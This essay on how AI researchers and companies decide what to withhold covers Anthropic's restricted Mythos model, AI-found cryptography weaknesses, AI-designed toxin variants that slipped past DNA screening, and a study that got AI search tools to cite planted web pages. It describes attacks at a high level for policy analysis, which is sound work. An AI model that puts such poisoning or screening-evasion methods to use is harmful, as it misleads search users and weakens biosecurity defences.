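| Journal boycott, 2018 | About 3,000 people, mostly academics | Fees for readers or authors | The signatories themselves |
| Letter to Springer, 2020 | More than 1,000 people from several fields | Biased and unsound crime prediction | The publisher |
| Google petition, 2020 | 2,695 employees and 4,302 others | An employer blocking a paper | Google's managers |
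| GPT-4chan statement, 2022 | 360 individuals | Hateful posts by undisclosed bots | Fellow researchers, by condemning it |
| Open-weight letter, 2026 | More than 270 organisations | Limits on open models | US policymakers |

In the two campaigns for restraint, researchers could point to the people at risk, and the work violated standards they already held, such as using sound data and being honest with the people in an experiment. Neither target was a leading laboratory. As the earlier reaction to GPT-2 suggested, it is much harder to gather signatures against an impressive technical result that might later help a criminal, because its victims are still hypothetical.

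More than 100 scientists in the neighbouring field of protein design, some of whom use AI in their work, have made a broader promise. They pledged to refrain from research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse" of their technologies, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The pledge binds only the people who signed it. It addresses misuse directly, perhaps because a harmful protein is easier to imagine than a harmful algorithm.

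The machine learning signatories trusted other researchers more than they trusted employers. They were willing to let a publisher turn down a paper, and Oakden-Rayner appealed to the standards of a research ethics board. Google's supporters and critics both accepted that somebody should check papers, but the critics wanted the checkers to give reasons and have no commercial stake in the decision. Only Amodei, in his reply, called for compulsory checks on releases, which the company he heads would also have to pass.

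## What researchers and laboratories withhold in practice

Withholding a result is harder than signing a letter, because the researcher may lose the credit for it. Most academic researchers still publish nearly everything they finish. The leading companies withhold a great deal, mostly to protect their products. People sometimes withhold work because it is dangerous. Most of the clear cases are recent and come from computer security, cryptography and biology, where it is fairly easy to say who would misuse a result and how.

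### Methods, code, data and weights

In the 2019 survey, 84% of respondents said researchers must always share high-level methods, and 22% said so about trained models. Academic papers roughly follow that order, but companies don't. This table is a rough guide to what each group shares:

| Part | Academic papers | Companies with closed models | Companies with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
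| High-level method | Almost always | In outline | Usually |
| Detailed method | Usually | Rarely | Often, with gaps |
| Code | Often | Rarely | Code to run the model, less often to train it |
| Data | Often, if already public | Almost never | Seldom |
| Weights | Sometimes | No | Yes |

Conferences have pushed hardest for researchers to release code. In 2019, NeurIPS had just begun to ask for it. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran a reproducibility programme at the conference, found that about three quarters of the papers accepted that year came with code, up from about half the year before.

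Readers often need more than code to check a result. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Only one met a simple marker for transparency, though with so few papers the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers, nearly all from company laboratories, on whether they released enough for meaningful scrutiny or properly explained what was withheld. The average was about 0.6 out of 2, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 scored zero.

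Companies also disclose little about the models they sell. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they tell the public about building and releasing their models. In the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of 41, down from 58 for the 14 companies in the 2024 edition. The average fell partly because the questions changed and the new edition added secretive companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Nearly all the companies disclosed little about their training data.

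A company can publish weights and still be secretive. Mistral scored 18 and Meta 31, though both had let people download their models. *Beyond the Binary* points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users can alter the model but cannot rebuild it. This is nearly backwards for safety, because the companies release what is most useful to a criminal and withhold what scientists would need to work out why the model behaves as it does.

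### Telling safety from commerce

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and that authors had to convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An employee said managers had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers about security flaws, and said it gives affected companies time to fix the flaws before publication.

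The embargo looks commercial, because it would cover a harmless method for training models more cheaply but might not cover a dangerous result that no competitor wants. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

Outsiders can infer a company's motives partly by comparing what it withholds with what an attacker would need. If the company also withholds similar but harmless work, danger is probably not its main reason. It is a good sign if the company gives independent critics access and names a date or event that would end the restriction, because a company with purely commercial motives has little reason to do either.

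National advantage is a harder motive to detect, because a government can have good safety reasons for keeping a discovery from its adversaries while using it against them. The details may look the same whether the motive is safety or advantage. The government's actions after its own systems are safe would be better evidence, though that evidence can take years to appear.

### Claude Mythos Preview

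In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. About 200 firms had access by the summer, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

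Some of the evidence that Mythos is dangerous is second-hand. In June, Senator Mark Warner recounted a private briefing from General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying and codebreaking agency. According to Warner, Rudd said that the model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK notes that the NSA issued no statement and that posts claiming it had confirmed a breach were false.

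Anthropic announced Mythos and said it was too risky to release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019. The delay gave the 200 firms time to do something useful, because software makers can repair flaws and send out updates. Critics of the GPT-2 decision had objected that there was nobody to warn about fake news and no fix to wait for, but that objection has little force for Mythos. Anthropic also had more specific evidence of danger than OpenAI had in February 2019.

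Other complaints about GPT-2 also apply to Mythos. Independent researchers who want to know how dangerous it is have to rely largely on Anthropic and the organisations it chose, and a warning about a powerful model also advertises it. AISLE, a security company, disputed that Mythos was far ahead of other models. It gave small, downloadable models the passages of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and the models reproduced much of the same analysis. This is limited evidence, because the test skipped finding the right passage among millions of lines, which is a large part of the work.

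Controlled access also depends on keeping other people out. *Unauthorized Group Claimed to Have Gained Access to Anthropic's Restricted Mythos* summarises a TechCrunch report that outsiders had used Mythos. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that anyone had compromised its internal systems. Even if the report is right, using a model through somebody's account is much less serious than stealing its weights, because Anthropic can close the account.

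The restriction lasted for months at least. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) noted that Mythos was still unreleased in late July. By then Anthropic was publishing research that its staff had done with the model.

### What Anthropic published about cryptography, and what it didn't

Anthropic's work on cryptography allows an unusually direct comparison, because the company published some attacks in full and withheld others.

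In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Mythos worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For the smallest test version of HAWK, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, then published full papers on HAWK and on an improved attack against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The designers confirmed the HAWK result and withdrew their scheme from the American standards process.

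There was little reason to withhold any of this. HAWK was still a candidate, so its designers could drop it before people relied on it. Anyone could also confirm that the attack worked by running it on the small version.

On 30 November Anthropic published further results, on the lattice mathematics behind several of the new quantum-resistant standards. According to Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the proposed attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use.

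Five days later the company took a very different approach. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

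Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the British agency responsible for cyber security, called the discovery of the cryptographic weaknesses new and valid but said it was not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The difference in treatment fits a safety motive. People depend on the affected systems today, and the remedy, newer standards based on different mathematics, takes a long time to install. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, defenders can respond, but only slowly, so a delay is valuable.

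The statement is less convincing in other respects. It gives no date or condition for publishing the methods. An attacker would also seem to gain little from knowing when the companies made the discoveries, though the dates might show how long the government had known. The NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it could have a use for a secret way to break codes. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Safety may explain the whole decision, but outsiders cannot rule out national advantage as a motive.

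### Rumours and rediscovery

Secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses caused problems even before the companies confirmed them. In October, Birch noted that cryptography was missing from a list of 376 mathematical papers by OpenAI, and asked why. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that employees then posted vague hints on social media and that some researchers claimed to have seen the findings. By 30 November, Germany's federal cyber security office was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026).

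On 2 December, American agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They described no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

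Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about publishing attacks on systems in use but opposes slowing the research itself. She doubts that a few laboratories, or any one country, can contain a mathematical discovery. By the companies' own account, two rival laboratories found such weaknesses separately within months. This supports her doubt, since a third laboratory could do the same.

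In March 2026, Google's quantum computing researchers estimated that breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin, among other things, would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). Earlier estimates were around 10 million. The researchers published their estimates but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations for the attack, because they thought these would give attackers a blueprint, BeInCrypto reports. No existing quantum computer was large enough to run the circuits.

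Google's redacted work on a quantum computing attack shows two problems with redaction that could also arise in machine learning. The first is that readers may doubt the result. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a contributor to an online forum for cryptographers asked whether anyone independent had reviewed the work, and was usually sceptical of attacks whose details were secret. The second is that others may rediscover what was withheld. Outside researchers soon worked out the hidden improvement, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*. Google had told them that a large saving was possible and roughly how large, which is a considerable help to anyone searching for it.

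Google DeepMind's November announcement about RSA is harder to classify because it isn't clear whether DeepMind held back any of the steps. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures that rely on old 1024-bit keys and to factor those keys. The case for withholding steps was fairly weak, since users could already switch to keys of 2048 bits or more, which remain secure, and the work made an expensive attack only somewhat cheaper. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that computing costs fell by a factor of 3.5 and that a single forgery takes four billion queries.

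### Biology

Biologists have done the most to arrange access for people who need withheld material. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order against lists of dangerous sequences, but AI tools can redesign a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar and the protein might still work. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether such redesigns would get past the screening.

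Researchers used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins and found that some screening programs missed many of them. They did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many variants would have worked. Before publishing, they spent months working with the makers of the screening programs to fix the gaps. The improved programs caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.

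The paper describes the problem and the fix, but researchers who want the sensitive data and code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks who they are and what they want the material for. The most hazardous material has the strictest conditions. This arrangement lets scientists who doubt the findings check them, and someone outside the research team decides who gets access. But the nonprofit will need funding to keep vetting applicants for as long as the material stays dangerous.

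The Arc Institute and its partners intervened much earlier, when they chose the training data for Evo 2, a model that predicts and writes genetic sequences. They trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. This let them publish almost everything in 2025, including the weights, code and data, without vetting anybody.

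The gap left by omitting viral sequences from the training data is not permanent, because many of these sequences are public and anyone with the model's weights can train it further. Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting sequences from viruses it had not seen. Further training takes some skill and computing power, so leaving out the data still stops casual misuse. It does much less to stop the trained biologists who would be most likely to succeed with such a model.

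### Withholding on a small budget

An academic team can withhold dangerous details without a large company's resources. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* tested whether people could get AI search tools to cite planted web pages. Eight of ten tools cited an invented concept within a week. The team also paid a marketing firm $14 to publish posts about a fictitious research topic, and one tool cited one of them within an hour of delivery.

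The researchers published their measurements but withheld their templates for writing the posts and any tools that would make manipulation easier. They had told the operators of all ten search tools about the problem, and six acknowledged the reports. Withholding only the templates and tools was sensible, though the measurements are also useful to manipulators. For example, they show that one article on a site the search tools favour can have more effect than 20 posts elsewhere.

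The commercial explanation is implausible here, because the researchers work at a university and a public research institute, and keeping the templates secret doesn't give them an obvious product to sell. They probably gave up little by withholding the templates, since these were not the main result of the paper.

### Strong models that anyone can download

While Anthropic restricted Mythos, other companies continued to publish the weights of powerful models. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, followed by Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

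These releases are closer than the Mythos restrictions to what most AI researchers in the London survey said they wanted, and to what the signatories of the open-weight letter asked for. Some publishers may have tested their models carefully first. But *Beyond the Binary* found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, and warned that one company may publish, with minimal checks, a model much like one that another considers too dangerous to release.

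Restricting a model therefore gives people time to prepare, roughly until others publish a comparable one. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, with the gap expected to shrink. A few months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but not to develop a vaccine.

### Who should decide?

In 2021, the Partnership on AI recommended that researchers write about the likely consequences of their work, and that laboratory managers consider harm early in a project and praise staff who find problems. It also recommended a separate conference panel for the few most worrying papers.

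The measures for researchers and managers take little effort, and managers can review a paper before anyone posts a preprint. A conference panel takes more effort because it needs specialists, and it usually acts too late. None of these measures removes the fear that a competitor will publish first, which could as easily lead a manager to speed up a paper as to delay it.

Navaie proposes a much more detailed procedure, for alignment research. Every restriction would need a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. (A company could use its own safety team in place of the expert for less important claims.) The committee would have to set out in writing:

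- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether cutting material or controlling access would reduce it
- which restriction applies: redaction, vetted access or delay
- when someone will reconsider the decision.

A public log would list the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision, and the names of the committee members. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new to the case.

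This would make it much harder to pass off a trade secret as a safety measure. The December cryptography statement would fall well short because it discloses that the companies withheld their methods but doesn't say who decided or give a date for reconsidering. The AI search paper would do better, since it explains the threat and lists the withheld material, but it offers no way for vetted researchers to get the templates.

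The scheme's weakness is that it makes withholding harder than publishing. A researcher who posts everything needs no committee, but one who wants to cut a paragraph must recruit at least two other people and complete a five-part form. The committee has grounds to refuse the restriction if any part is missing, and the procedure sets no deadline for the committee. A week before a conference deadline, the hypothetical voice team would find it easiest to upload the weights.

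Navaie acknowledges that a laboratory adopting the rules alone would bear the expense while its rivals carried on as before, so conferences and funders would have to impose them. One suggestion is that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on independent attempts to refute important claims. That would pay for checking results, but it wouldn't compensate researchers for leaving a paper unpublished.

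The written assessment also leaves out how soon someone else is likely to make the same discovery. It should include an estimate, because that timing determines how long a restriction can be useful. The public log could make the discovery happen sooner. Rivals who read that a laboratory has withheld a method of attack learn that one exists, and in November specialists quickly started guessing from much less information.

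### Why practice lags behind stated support

Respondents to the 2019 survey gave up nothing by supporting review, but researchers who withhold a finished result can lose credit for it. A team could publish a digital fingerprint of its paper, a short code computed from the text, and later use it to prove that it had the result on that date. This is only a partial remedy, because hiring committees count papers and a fingerprint does not earn citations.

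The voice team can post its paper as a preprint before anyone outside the team has considered whether it could be used for fraud. A researcher who sincerely favours review would have to arrange it specially, while co-authors are eager to post the paper.

Machine learning also lacks a shared body that could advise on a dangerous result. Each conference judges only its own submissions, and each company has its own rules. Cryptographers have set up something closer to such a body. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that they formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group in November, as the rumours spread, to assess claimed advances in codebreaking. It had 21 experts from universities including MIT and Stanford, according to Tangermann. A similar group would be harder to set up in machine learning because no single panel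 would have the right experts to assess both a paper that might help fraudsters and one that might help someone design a toxin.

The gap between support and practice may also be smaller than it looks. The 2019 question was about holding a serious discussion, which leaves no public trace if the paper is then published in full. Known cases of withheld papers are rare, so researchers either seldom withhold work or seldom admit it, but they could be reviewing their work far more often than they withhold it.
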